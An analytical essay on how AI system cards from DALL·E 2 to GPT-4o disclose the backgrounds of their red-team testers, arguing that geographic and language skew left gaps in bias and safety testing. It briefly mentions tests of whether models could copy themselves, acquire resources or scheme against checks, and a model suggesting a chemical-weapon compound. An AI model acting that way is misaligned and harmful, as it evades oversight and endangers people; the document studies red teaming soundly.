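# What AI developers' system cards admit about who tested their models

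## Red teams, system cards and what can be disclosed about testers

Before releasing a new model, an AI developer usually asks people to try to make it fail, a practice called red teaming. Some of these testers are employees, and others are outside specialists such as chemists, lawyers, security researchers and experts in disinformation. Developers report on red teaming in system cards, which they publish with a model to describe its risks, the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. A system card that describes wide testing by outsiders encourages readers to trust it, but how much trust it deserves depends partly on who those outsiders were. Since 2022, developers have published very different amounts of information about them.

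### Red teaming

The term "red teaming" comes from military war games and reached AI through cybersecurity. Few people in AI without a military or security background knew it when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), a critique of current practice. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then.

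OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) uses the definition of red teaming from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report by Miles Brundage and many co-authors on how developers can support their claims about their systems. Red teaming means "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in a plan, organisation or technology. Dedicated teams often do this work, and try to think and act like attackers.

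OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that, for simplicity, it used "red teaming" loosely to include stress testing and boundary testing, which look for odd cases at the edges of a system's behaviour. In its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), a submission to the US standards institute, the company extended the term to ordinary requests that happen to produce harmful answers. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed industry cases and the research literature and concluded that the meaning of the term remains unsettled. They warned that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". When reading system cards, it is useful to take the term broadly, as structured testing in which people try to make an AI system fail or cause harm.

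Developers usually speak of internal, external and automated red teaming, which mixes the question of who tests with the question of how. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) separates the two. Internal red teams consist of the developer's own staff. They are useful early on and when legal or intellectual-property concerns keep outsiders away. External red teamers are not employed by the developer. They may be individual experts, academic groups, specialist firms or members of the public taking part in a challenge. In automated red teaming, a model or a template generates the hostile prompts, and a classifier (a program that sorts text or images into categories) may grade the answers. People still choose the starting examples and the grading criteria, so it still matters who they are.

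Outsiders are worth bringing in because they have less stake in a good result and know things the staff do not. Ahmad and colleagues mention regional politics, cultural context, law and medicine. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate AI systems, treats diverse backgrounds as a requirement for covering the range of possible harms. In the 2020 report, Brundage and his co-authors proposed that companies pool their red teams, but noted that pooling might make everyone's approach too similar and create a false sense of security. They were thinking of methods, but the same reasoning applies to testers with similar backgrounds.

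Red teaming also has limits, whoever the testers are. OpenAI told NIST that it aims for breadth over depth and cannot by itself give the probability that a model will produce harmful content. Red teaming can show that a failure exists, but if testers find none, readers learn only about the areas those testers examined.

### System cards

*System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) proposed system cards as a step beyond existing documentation such as model cards and datasheets. A system card would outline a whole system's components, how they interact, and how the system uses data, including protected information about people. The researchers worked at Meta, whose *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) presented the idea as a way to explain the ranking and recommendation systems in its consumer products.

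OpenAI borrowed the name "system card", with acknowledgement, for a document closer to a safety report. The *GPTV System Card* (2023), on the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, is typical. It covers what OpenAI learned from early users, the evaluations it built, the main findings of expert red teamers, and the mitigations it put in place before release. A card mostly describes a model at launch, though OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists updates and addenda alongside the cards for new models.

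Developers decide what goes into a system card. Ahmad and colleagues write that those who run a red-teaming exercise "might choose to disclose" its scope, the versions tested and the backgrounds of the testers. The law has begun to limit that discretion slightly. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report that includes the languages a model supports and any involvement of third-party evaluators. ZwillGen, another law firm, reads the evaluator requirement as applying only to the largest developers and notes that a system card can fulfil these obligations. A developer can still list a language as supported when none of its testers spoke it.

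### Three kinds of skew

Tester skew means that some groups are over-represented among the people who test a model. It is easily confused with training data skew, which means that some languages, places or kinds of people are over-represented in the material the model learns from. For instance, OpenAI reported that most of GPT-4's pretraining text was in English. Both differ from Western defaults, which are the Western people, settings or assumptions a model uses in its outputs when the user hasn't specified any.

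OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) clearly describes such defaults in a model that generates images from text. When a prompt didn't specify what people looked like, they tended to appear White, female and young, and OpenAI also saw "a tendency toward taking a Western point-of-view more generally". It confirmed the pattern in an alpha trial, an early release to a small number of users on ChatGPT and the chat platform Discord.

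As a remedy, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT rewrote prompts. ChatGPT already rewrote vague requests before passing them to the image model, and OpenAI tuned its instructions so that the rewritten requests described a wider variety of people. On an internal test of how well the rewriting matched OpenAI's intentions, the score rose from 60.8 to 64.0. A second rewriting step by another model raised it to 77.1, but OpenAI launched without that step because it added delay and complexity. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another. The company conceded that its chosen mix of people might not match the makeup of any actual culture.

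The remark on a Western point of view concerns the pictures, and none of this is an admission about testers. The model could have behaved the same way whether its testers were all American or came from thirty countries, and an all-American team could have noticed the Western point of view. The same card also describes a problem with the training data. OpenAI's filters for sexual imagery had removed a disproportionate number of images of women, and the company loosened the filters partly for that reason. Different testers would not have restored those images, although they might have changed how soon someone noticed the effect. Data, defaults and testing are usually linked in this way: skewed data can produce a skewed default, and skewed testing makes that default more likely to remain until release.

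### Where the choice of testers affects the results

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a friendly notice telling residents of a Mumbai apartment block why its flats should go only to vegetarian families. In Indian cities, a vegetarians-only rule can keep out Muslims and Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste order, without mentioning either group. Many people who grew up elsewhere would think the rule was only about food.

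Testing starts from a list of risks. According to Ahmad and colleagues, a developer's internal teams generally set the first priorities because they know the model and have seen the early results, and external testers then refine or expand the list. The paper's sample question on bias lists race, ethnicity, religion and political affiliation, and singles out decisions about hiring, education and credit. It doesn't mention caste or housing, though an "etc." leaves room for caste, and the paper encourages testers to adapt the questions. A tester who has looked for a flat in Mumbai might well add both, but without such a tester, housing may never be assigned to anyone.

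Suppose housing gets onto the list anyway. The testers then write the prompts that occur to them. Someone from Ohio asks for a rental advert that excludes Black tenants. The model refuses, a few rewordings fail too, and the tester reports that the model handles housing discrimination well. Nobody has tried a prompt with the word "vegetarian". Testing of DALL·E 3 found a simpler version of the same problem, in which harmless phrases such as "red liquid" could stand in for "blood" and produce content that OpenAI wanted to block. Any English speaker can think of that substitution, but others, such as "vegetarian", take local knowledge.

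The prompt might still get tried, perhaps because a program generated it along with thousands of others. If the model then writes a warm paragraph about shared values and cooking smells, a person, or a classifier that a person has set up, must decide whether this counts as a failure. The paragraph contains no slur or threat, so a reader who does not know what such rules do will let it pass. Safeguards can also flag acceptable text. OpenAI warned that GPT-4's safeguards, which it had tested mostly in English, were likely to label some text hateful that would not be hateful in another culture.

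A tester who flags the notice also has to rate its severity. OpenAI's red teamers usually document findings in a set format. Ahmad and colleagues list its common elements: the prompt and output, a category, a risk level such as low, medium or high, and notes on how the tester arrived at it. One tester might rate the notice low because it is polite and concerns food, while another, whose relatives have lost flats to such rules, might rate it high. The rating can matter because red teamers' findings contribute to safeguards and may inform the decision to release a feature. OpenAI told NIST that red teaming does not provide enough information to quantify severity, so there is no measurement to settle the disagreement.

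A gap at any of these points can outlast the exercise. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate more examples from red teamers' prompts, then built automated evaluations on the enlarged set. If the subject had been housing and no tester had written a vegetarian notice, the generated examples would probably have lacked one too, and later models would not be tested on it. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 card that its selection of testers had likely influenced how they probed the model and interpreted risks.

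Not every skew is a defect. Chemists must judge whether a model has given a workable route to a nerve agent, and a chemist in Lagos should reach the same verdict as one in Leeds. Ahmad and colleagues note that the right mix of testers depends on the model. OpenAI prioritized fields such as natural science and cybersecurity for GPT-4, and experience with misleading images and questions of representation for DALL·E 3. A varied team also doesn't help much if its instructions confine it to a few scenarios that the developer wrote in advance. Testers' country and language matter most when the harm depends on what words or images mean to the people who receive them, which covers much of what ordinary users do with a chatbot.

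### Five levels of disclosure

Developers' disclosures about their testers fall into five levels, ranked from most to least informative about the limits of the testing.

| Level | What the developer publishes | What a reader still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Admission of skew | A statement that the testers were unrepresentative in a named way | How large the imbalance was, unless figures come with it |
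| Composition figures | Counts of testers, countries or languages, with no statement of skew | How the testers were spread across those countries, and what each of them tested |
| List of expert fields | The subjects the testers knew, such as chemistry or law | Where they lived and which languages they worked in |
| Names of testing organisations | The outside bodies that had access to the model | Which people in those bodies did the work |
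| Silence | Nothing about who the testers were | Whether outsiders took part at all |

Composition figures look more exact than an admission, but they rank lower because they may not show which way the group of testers leaned, as an admission does. Ninety-nine testers from thirty countries, for example, could be seventy Americans and one person from each of the other twenty-nine.

The levels rank how much a reader learns about the testers, not how good the testing was. A developer that publishes nothing may have recruited its testers very well. Admitting a skew among testers doesn't improve the testing and gives critics something to quote, so developers have little incentive to be frank.

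A single card can fit several levels of disclosure. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI admitted that its pool of testers was skewed, gave a count ("more than 50 experts"), listed thirteen fields from fairness to healthcare, and named one organisation, the Alignment Research Center, which tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The DALL·E 3 card is harder to place. In its acknowledgements, OpenAI thanks sixteen testers by name but gives no country, language or profession for any of them. The card belongs with those that name organisations, because a patient reader could look up the sixteen people but OpenAI did not describe them as a group.

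## The admissions in the DALL·E 2 and GPT-4 documents, 2022 to 2023

### Twenty-three testers for DALL·E 2

In April 2022 OpenAI gave a few hundred people access to DALL·E 2, the image generator that came before DALL·E 3. At the same time it published *DALL·E 2 Preview - Risks and Limitations* on the code-sharing site GitHub, and it later linked to the document from the DALL·E 3 card. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI credited the document as one of the sources for the system card format and cited it as an example of asking outside experts to attack a model in their own fields.

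Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reported that in February, before releasing DALL·E 2, OpenAI invited 23 external researchers to look for flaws in it. One of their main suggestions, which OpenAI followed, was to limit the first release to trusted users. It gave about 400 people access, some of them employees and board members and the rest academics and artists it had picked. None could use the system commercially.

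OpenAI had been less cautious with GPT-3, an earlier text generator, letting selected companies use it commercially while scholars were still testing it for bias. When Vox asked in 2021, Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI's policy team conceded that the company might have to change the order of bias testing and commercial use for future models.

A small group of outsiders influenced who could use DALL·E 2, so it matters who they were. Vox called them researchers but did not report where they lived, what they had studied or whether OpenAI paid them. However well OpenAI chose them, 23 people could have first-hand knowledge of only a few of the places where an image generator might be used.

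In the same article, OpenAI explained why it published its models' weaknesses. Its document included sample images of lawyers and flight attendants that showed gender and racial bias. Miles Brundage, whose 2020 report had supplied the definition of red teaming, was by then OpenAI's head of policy research. He told Vox that nobody in the industry had a foolproof answer to bias, so much of the work was being open with users about the remaining limitations. That is a reasonable defence when a problem has no known solution, but it is weaker for tester skew, which a developer can reduce by recruiting different people.

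### How the GPT-4 red team worked

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to test it that month. They tested several versions, including GPT-4-early, which could follow instructions but had few safeguards, and later ones whose safeguards were still in development. OpenAI first guessed which areas carried the most risk, had people test them, adjusted the list, and repeated the process as it added protections. It released GPT-4 in March 2023.

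The red teamers' work affected GPT-4 itself as well as the report on it. OpenAI used a large set of prompts to teach the model which requests to refuse. Most came from users of its products who had consented, but the company added prompts written by its red teamers, along with others from existing datasets and some generated by its models. It also used the red teamers' findings to decide which automatic evaluations to build. If the red teamers had shared a blind spot, the training prompts they wrote would have had the same gap. Prompts from ordinary users could have made up for some of this, since anyone with an account could supply them. However, OpenAI did not describe where those users lived either.

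### Four sentences on tester skew

OpenAI admits the skew in four sentences. They are in the card's section on evaluation methods, directly after the list of thirteen fields from which OpenAI drew its experts.

OpenAI chose testers for their prior research or experience in the risk areas, and concluded that this biased the group towards people with certain backgrounds, such as "significant higher education or industry experience". That is hardly a fault in technical fields such as chemistry. But a footnote defines expertise as including "lived experiences". By that definition, a tenant turned away by a dozen landlords would count as an expert on housing discrimination. The admission suggests that OpenAI chose few testers, if any, for that kind of experience.

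OpenAI chose the fields before looking for people who knew them, based on problems already seen in language models and on areas of growing user interest. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes the same order as general practice, with the first list of priorities guiding whom the company recruits. OpenAI would therefore have no reason to look for a tester who understood a risk that nobody had yet reported, such as a model helping landlords to keep out Dalits.

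OpenAI also wrote that participants "typically have ties to English-speaking, Western countries", and gave the US, Canada and the UK as examples. Both "typically" and "ties" are vague. "Typically" could mean 60% of participants or 95%, and "ties" could describe a doctor in Lagos with a London degree or a lifelong UK resident.

OpenAI also gave no reason for this part of the skew. Choosing experts explains why the testers had degrees, but it doesn't explain the geographic skew, since people study chemistry, law and medicine in every large country. Perhaps OpenAI's staff recruited through people they knew, had trouble paying people abroad, or found it simpler to work in English. Each cause would need a different remedy. An open call for applications, for example, would help OpenAI find testers its staff didn't know, but it wouldn't make paying people abroad any easier.

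OpenAI wrote that its selection of red teamers "introduces some biases" and likely influenced both how they interpreted particular risks and how they probed politics, values and the model's default behaviour. This is the most useful part of the admission, because it connects who tested GPT-4 to the results that readers should doubt. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) cites the AI ethicist Rumman Chowdhury's argument that diverse perspectives are essential when red teaming covers race, gender, sexuality, politics or class.

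The sample prompts in the card fit this part of the admission. One is a request for Facebook posts discouraging women in San Francisco from having an abortion, with the names of local clinics. Another is written as a post on a gun rights forum asking where to buy unlicensed guns, and a third is a request for the Twitter biography of a white nationalist. None of the examples in the body of the card concerns an election or a political party in Asia, Africa or Latin America. This is weak evidence, since OpenAI said it had cherry-picked the examples and did not identify who wrote them, but the company did choose them to explain the risks to its readers.

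In the last of the four sentences, OpenAI says its way of finding researchers probably favoured the risks that are "top of mind" among academics and at AI firms. The card covers twelve areas of risk, including "acceleration", the danger that releasing GPT-4 would push rival AI developers to move faster and take less care. That is a serious concern, but mostly for people who follow the AI industry. OpenAI recruited expert forecasters to study it, choosing them by their record in forecasting competitions.

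By contrast, OpenAI noted that its bias testing had focused on how the model portrays groups of people, and less on harms of allocation, which arise when a system affects who gets opportunities or resources. The notice about vegetarian tenants in Mumbai is a harm of allocation. For such cases, OpenAI relied partly on rules that banned using its models for high-risk government decisions in areas such as policing and asylum, and for giving legal or health advice, but a landlord writing a notice would break neither rule.

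The lean towards academics continued after GPT-4. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) identified 107 relevant datasets and code repositories while looking for people to interview about red teaming language models. Academics produced 39 alone and 34 with industry, while industry alone produced 19 and open-source communities 15. All 22 interviewees had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. The datasets and repositories cover only published work, and companies do much of their red teaming in private. Only three of the 16 invited industry practitioners agreed to take part, so the interviews probably lean further towards universities than the field does. A developer that recruits from people with published work on red teaming will still find mostly academics.

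### What OpenAI left out of the passage

The passage contains no figures, and OpenAI did not say what share of testers came from any country or had a doctorate. It also did not name the languages the red teamers worked in, although it had measured the model's knowledge in many languages.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), to which the system card is attached, describes a test using machine-translated multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. In 24 of the 26 languages considered, GPT-4 beat every earlier model's best score in English. OpenAI highlighted its strong performance in Latvian, Welsh and Swahili, for which there was little training text.

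A reader can learn from the GPT-4 documents how the model handles exam questions in Swahili, but not whether anyone tried to get hate speech out of it in Swahili. Exam questions come with an answer key, so OpenAI could score the Swahili version without a Swahili speaker. Deciding whether a paragraph is hateful requires someone who knows the language and the groups mentioned. That explains why OpenAI might have tested for harm in fewer languages, but naming the ones it did cover would have taken very little effort.

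The card shows that some of the testing went beyond English. Red teamers got GPT-4 to write text favourable to autocratic governments in multiple languages that OpenAI did not name. OpenAI called the results preliminary and said that more testing was needed to find out whether the choice of language affects the model's output, so at the time of release it did not know whether a request that failed in English would succeed in another language.

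OpenAI also did not say which findings were affected by its choice of testers, which it conceded had probably influenced how they probed politics. Five pages after that admission, it drew on red teaming to suggest that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many domains, particularly with a human editor, and did not repeat the warning. If the testers knew American politics best, the finding may hold for American propaganda but overstate or understate what GPT-4 could do in Indonesia. The model might write worse in Indonesian, or its safeguards might be weaker there.

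OpenAI also did not promise a remedy, such as recruiting more widely or testing again with other people. The closest it came was in the card's conclusion, which lists steps that OpenAI is taking and recommends to other developers, including testing safeguards on datasets in multiple languages. That would help, but a developer could do it by having software translate English prompts. The same testers would then still decide what to ask, and a prompt about excluding Black tenants in Ohio would still describe an American situation after translation.

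Where OpenAI put the admission affects who will see it. In the card's overview, the company says it engaged more than 50 experts and explains what they contributed, but neither the overview nor the conclusion mentions that most had ties to a few countries. Many people read only the beginning and end of a long technical document, so they would learn how many experts were involved but miss the admission.

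OpenAI makes a related admission sixteen pages later, in a footnote about safeguards. It had designed and built its mitigations and measurements mostly in English and from a "US-centric point of view". The examples it used to train the model to behave well were also mostly in English. It had some evidence that safeguards carry over to other languages but had not tested this robustly.

The footnote about safeguards and the earlier passage about testers do not refer to each other, but a reader needs both. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. If the measurement was mostly in English, the figure describes mostly English requests. Testers who spoke other languages might have caught safeguards that failed in those languages, but the earlier passage gives little reason to think there were many such testers. The testing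 was therefore thinnest in the languages where the safeguards were least certain.

### Forty-one names and fourteen interviews

OpenAI's acknowledgements thank 41 adversarial testers and red teamers by name but give no country, employer or field for any of them. OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts, so at least ten are not named. A reader could look up the 41 one by one, but their surnames would not reliably show where they were based. Lexin Zhou, for example, was a junior researcher in Valencia.

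*OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), a *Financial Times* article published a month after the release, drew on interviews with more than a dozen of the testers and listed fourteen of them with their institutions and countries. All fourteen are among the 41 testers named in the card, so the article provides these missing details for about a third of them.

| Country given by the *Financial Times* | Testers interviewed |
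|---|---|
| United States | 9 |
| United States and Iran | 1 |
| Spain | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 1 |
| Kenya | 1 |

Eleven of the fourteen had ties to the US or the UK, which matches OpenAI's description. Ten worked or studied at a university or college, which supports what OpenAI wrote about education. Four of those ten came from just two institutions, Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and the Polytechnic University of Valencia. Colleagues may have recommended one another, or OpenAI may have found several suitable people in the same place. The fourteen are the testers who spoke to a newspaper, so the proportions may not hold for the whole group.

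There are no official figures for how many testers came from each field, and outsiders describe the team differently. Murgia called it an eclectic mix of white-collar professionals, largely based in the US and Europe. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* describes the same group as coming primarily from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the industry's term for work against abuse on online platforms. The card lists these as two of the thirteen fields and doesn't rank them. They don't dominate among the fourteen interviewees either, who included a chemist, a writing teacher, a labour economist and a lawyer. The paper's description could still be right about the testers who gave no interviews, but the card has no percentages to check it against.

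### What the testers told the *Financial Times*

According to Murgia, each tester spent 10 to 40 hours on GPT-4 over several months, and most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. A team of about fifty would have spent 500 to 2,000 hours in total. That is a modest amount of time for a model with uses in almost every profession, and it had to cover subjects ranging from nerve agents to plagiarism.

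One of the fourteen, Boru Gollo, was a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African on the team, so the whole continent accounted for between 10 and 40 hours of testing. Gollo told the newspaper that at one point the model "acted like a white person talking to me", and that asking about a particular group could produce a biased or very prejudicial answer. OpenAI acknowledged in response that GPT-4 could still show biases.

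A more typical tester could easily miss the point about tone, because people are unlikely to notice how a chatbot talks if it talks like those around them. But the remark is one person's recollection of one moment, and the article gives neither the prompt nor the version of the model. Gollo also could not represent all of Africa. A Kenyan lawyer would probably recognise an insult aimed at a Kenyan community, but has no special knowledge of sectarian language in Egypt or politics in Senegal.

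Roya Pakzad, the founder of a nonprofit that works on technology and human rights, tested GPT-4 in English and Farsi. She looked for bias about gender, race and religion, especially in answers about head coverings. She found overt stereotypes about marginalised communities, even in later versions of the model. She also found that GPT-4 made up names, numbers and events more often in Farsi than in English.

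OpenAI did not break down its own fabrication figures by language, so they could not have shown readers this difference. In its internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding invented claims about the world, and 29 points higher at avoiding invented details when working from a supplied text. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI mentioned that the model performs less well for speakers of some languages, but it did not connect this with fabrication. A Farsi speaker who read only the card would probably have expected the same improvement as everyone else. Pakzad's finding suggests otherwise, although the article does not give the size of the gap.

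The *Financial Times* listed Pakzad under both the US and Iran, so in the card's terms she had ties to an English-speaking, Western country, like most of the team. But she was useful here because she could also work in Farsi. OpenAI's wording therefore obscures some variety within the majority, and a list of the testers' languages would have been fairer to the company and more useful to readers.

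Other interviews show what the usual kind of tester could do well. Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor at the University of Rochester, used GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. With added tools that gave it access to scientific papers and a directory of manufacturers, the model also found a place to make the compound. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, was surprised by how detailed the model's answers about attacking military systems were. She and other security testers then saw the answers become considerably safer during testing.

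Maarten Sap, who studies toxic language at Carnegie Mellon, said that OpenAI had done "a pretty darn good job" of removing overt toxicity. Sap, who is queer, tried hard to get the model to recommend conversion therapy, which claims to change people's sexual orientation. GPT-4 pushed back, even when he posed as someone religious or from the American South. This was a good test, and it drew on Sap's own life and his knowledge of American society. A tester from Kampala might have posed as a Ugandan pastor and written partly in Luganda. Sap's result doesn't show whether GPT-4 would have resisted that just as firmly.

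Many of the testers told Murgia that OpenAI's safety assessment had been rigorous. They had taken part in it, and most of those interviewed had been paid, so their praise calls for some caution. But several also criticised the model in the same interviews, so they were probably not just being loyal. Their praise is also compatible with Pakzad's complaint, because a team can test chemistry and English-language abuse thoroughly and still leave Farsi to one person.

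### Candour or disclaimer

OpenAI's admission can be read as candour, because it gives readers information they can use. On learning that GPT-4's testers mostly had ties to the US, Canada and the UK, a legal aid office in Nairobi would know to run its own checks before relying on the model's answers about Kenyan communities, while a chemistry department in Ohio would have little reason to worry. If OpenAI had reported only that it used "more than 50 experts", both would have been equally confident.

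OpenAI also took some risk by publishing its models' weaknesses. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and failures involving AI, has an entry on bias in DALL·E 2. The Japanese version of the entry, *インシデント 179* ("Incident 179"), lists three reports, and the earliest is OpenAI's own document on risks and limitations.

The other reading is that the admission was a disclaimer that protected OpenAI without improving anything. Murgia reported that within a month of the release, a tech ethics group had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that GPT-4 was biased and deceptive. A company facing such a charge benefits from having put its product's limitations in writing, whether or not users read them. The admission appears in the methods section, far from the results it qualifies, which fits this reading better than the first. Sara Kingsley, the labour economist on the red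 team, told the newspaper that developers should advertise a model's harms and risks clearly, "like a nutrition label", which OpenAI's four sentences do not do.

The timing counts against OpenAI more heavily. It had about seven months between the start of recruitment and the release, and it described its red teaming as a series of rounds in which it adjusted its approach as it learned. It could have used a later round to bring in more people like Gollo and Pakzad. The card doesn't show when OpenAI noticed the skew, so it may have noticed too late to fix it before the release. But OpenAI could easily have checked where its testers lived at any time, and checking early would have left months to correct the skew.

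OpenAI seems to have understood how little a disclaimer can do. In a footnote to its list of twelve risks, it said that the list was not meant to be the best possible one, but that saying so "doesn't prevent it from valorizing some perspectives and framings". Disclosures about testers have the same limit. Readers who learn that American and British experts probed GPT-4's politics still don't know what Kenyan or Iranian experts would have found.

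The admission is useful only as a warning. It gives readers good reason to trust the results on politics and values outside the US, Canada and the UK considerably less, but little reason to change their trust in the results on chemistry and hacking.

The admission may have had some effect after GPT-4, when OpenAI issued an open call for testers, though OpenAI did not say that the admission had prompted the change. OpenAI's *Red Teaming Network* invites people from 26 fields, including anthropology, sociology, and languages and linguistics, none of which were among GPT-4's thirteen. OpenAI doesn't require experience with AI, and it promises to pay members for the projects they join. This addresses two of the weaknesses that OpenAI had admitted, since people can apply without knowing anyone at the company, and the fields reach further beyond the usual concerns of AI firms. But these are still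 mostly academic and professional fields, and an open call can still attract applicants mainly from the US and the UK.

OpenAI later wrote in its *GPT-4o System Card*, which covers a model that can hold spoken conversations, that its red teaming built on the effort described in the GPT-4 card. Whether OpenAI also corrected the skew in that earlier effort depends on whom it recruited next. For GPT-4o, it reported how many countries and languages its testers represented.

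## Counts of countries and languages replace the admission, late 2023 to 2024

The admission disappeared from OpenAI's system cards in September 2023, but counts of countries and languages did not appear until August 2024. OpenAI named its testers in the cards for two models released in between, but wrote almost nothing else about them.

### Names without descriptions

OpenAI published the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card*, which covers the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, on 25 September 2023. The card thanks 25 testers by name but gives no country, language or employer for any of them. It also does not repeat OpenAI's admission about GPT-4's testers from six months earlier. It calls the testers experts and says that those who tested medical advice had medical training. The card comes closest to the fourth of the five levels of disclosure, the names of testing organisations, but like the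 DALL·E 3 card it lists only individual red teamers.

When OpenAI mentions its external experts, it cites the web page of its Red Teaming Network, which had opened for applications only six days earlier. That page describes the people OpenAI hoped to recruit, not the 25 who had already tested the model.

One finding suggests that a tester knew the United States well. GPT-4V explained the historical meaning of the Templar cross, a crusader emblem, but missed that American hate groups had adopted it. This is a good test, and OpenAI chose which findings to print, so the example doesn't show where the testers lived. But most countries have symbols of this kind, and OpenAI printed no example of a hate symbol that takes knowledge of India or Nigeria to recognize.

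OpenAI described one group of testers well in the same card. It said that Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for visually impaired people, had tried GPT-4V with nearly 200 blind and low-vision users, a group that later grew to 16,000. The users reported that the model sometimes made things up with great confidence, such as an item that wasn't on a menu. They also wanted it to describe faces, which OpenAI had treated mainly as a privacy risk. These people were early users rather than red teamers, but a reader can see why their opinion was worth having.

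The DALL·E 3 card followed on 3 October. Seven of its sixteen named testers had also worked on GPT-4V. OpenAI did not repeat the admission in this card either. It wrote that red teaming is "not intended to be a comprehensive assessment" of every risk, and that the risks it had explored were only illustrative. That caveat applies to all red teaming, so it gives readers no reason to doubt one result more than another. The GPT-4 admission had given them such a reason by pointing to politics and values. A similar warning would have been useful for DALL·E 3, because bias and representation were among the four kinds of risk OpenAI considered when planning the testing.

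### What the open call asked for

OpenAI had meanwhile begun to look for different testers. It issued the call for its Red Teaming Network on 19 September 2023, a few days before the GPT-4V card, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI seeks diverse group of domain experts* (2023). OpenAI listed 26 fields of expertise, invited experts from around the world, and promised to prioritise "geographic as well as domain diversity" when choosing among them. Its criteria also included membership of traditionally underrepresented groups and fluency in more than one language.

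These criteria closely match the weaknesses of the GPT-4 team, but they are loose. A Canadian who speaks English and French counts as fluent in more than one language, just as a Kenyan who speaks English, Swahili and Luo does. OpenAI set no targets for regions or languages, so it could have met the criteria with a few people from outside the usual countries.

The call also sought a standing group that OpenAI could consult throughout development, instead of choosing testers separately for each big release, as it had for GPT-4. A member might work as little as five to ten hours in a year, whereas the GPT-4 testers had worked 10 to 40 hours over several months. If only one member comes from a country, that country may get only five hours of testing. OpenAI did promise to emphasise new perspectives from one project to the next, which should help keep the same few people from doing all the work.

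Members often have to sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI warned that some work might stay confidential indefinitely. That makes OpenAI's own disclosures more important. The *Financial Times* reported some of what the GPT-4 card left out because testers were free to talk to a reporter, but later testers may not be.

Applications closed on 1 December 2023, too late for the call to have affected the testing of GPT-4V or DALL·E 3. Testing of GPT-4o began in early March 2024.

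### More than 100 testers for GPT-4o

In the GPT-4o card, dated 8 August 2024, OpenAI reported working with more than 100 external red teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them and represented "geographic backgrounds of 29 different countries". They tested the model in four phases from March to late June.

| Phase | Testers | What they worked with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions still in development, in single exchanges of speech or text |
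| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safeguards, which also accepted images, in some longer conversations |
| 3 | 65 | Later versions with improved safeguards, which could also produce images |
| 4 | 65 | Near-final versions, in live spoken conversations through the iPhone app |

The card reaches the second level of disclosure, composition figures, and meets the two levels below it. OpenAI listed the testers' fields and thanked 97 of them and three organisations by name. METR tested how well the model could carry out long tasks on its own, and Apollo Research tested whether it could scheme, meaning game the checks people place on it. OpenAI did not explain what the third, Virtue AI, had done.

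The list contains the same 26 fields as the Red Teaming Network's call, in the same order, from cognitive science to languages and linguistics. OpenAI noted that the testers had reported their own expertise, so the list probably reproduces the options on a form. The match is good evidence that OpenAI used the network to find testers, but the list doesn't show how many testers each field had.

The names are better evidence of new recruitment. At least 13 of the 97 had worked on GPT-4, GPT-4V or DALL·E 3, so up to 84 were new. Neither Boru Gollo, the lawyer in Nairobi, nor Roya Pakzad, who had tested GPT-4 in Farsi, is on the list. Others may have replaced them, and a few testers went unnamed, but a reader cannot confirm that GPT-4o had a tester in Kenya or one who worked in Farsi.

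OpenAI did not repeat in the card that its testers were unrepresentative, or report that this had changed. It came closest in a passage on emotional reliance, which describes testers and staff talking to the model as if they had formed a bond with it ("This is our last day together"). OpenAI wrote that "more diverse user populations" would help it define this risk. It thereby conceded that the people who had used the model so far were not varied enough to settle the question, but only for this one risk, and it did not indicate who was missing.

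### What the counts leave out

OpenAI's figures of 100 people from 29 countries could describe a group with 72 people from one country and one from each of the other 28, or a group with three or four from each country. The GPT-4 admission could still be true of the first group but would clearly be false of the second. OpenAI could have removed most of the doubt by giving an upper limit, such as "no more than a fifth from any one country".

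The phrase "geographic backgrounds" is also vague. A woman born in Lagos who has lived in Toronto since she was four has a Nigerian background, and so does a woman who has never left Lagos. Both could be valuable testers, but only the second is likely to know what people in Lagos are arguing about this year. OpenAI had been just as vague when it wrote of GPT-4's testers' "ties" to countries. If it described a tester who grew up in Kenya and made her career in London by her British ties in 2023 and her Kenyan background in 2024, readers of the two cards would get different impressions of the same person.

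The count of languages has a similar problem, because testers who speak a language may not have tested the model in it. A Polish chemist may find it easier to ask about nerve agents in English because she reads the research in English. Red teamers did some testing in other languages, since OpenAI listed "multilingual observations" among the things they covered. But it didn't name any of the languages they used or report how many of the 45 they tried.

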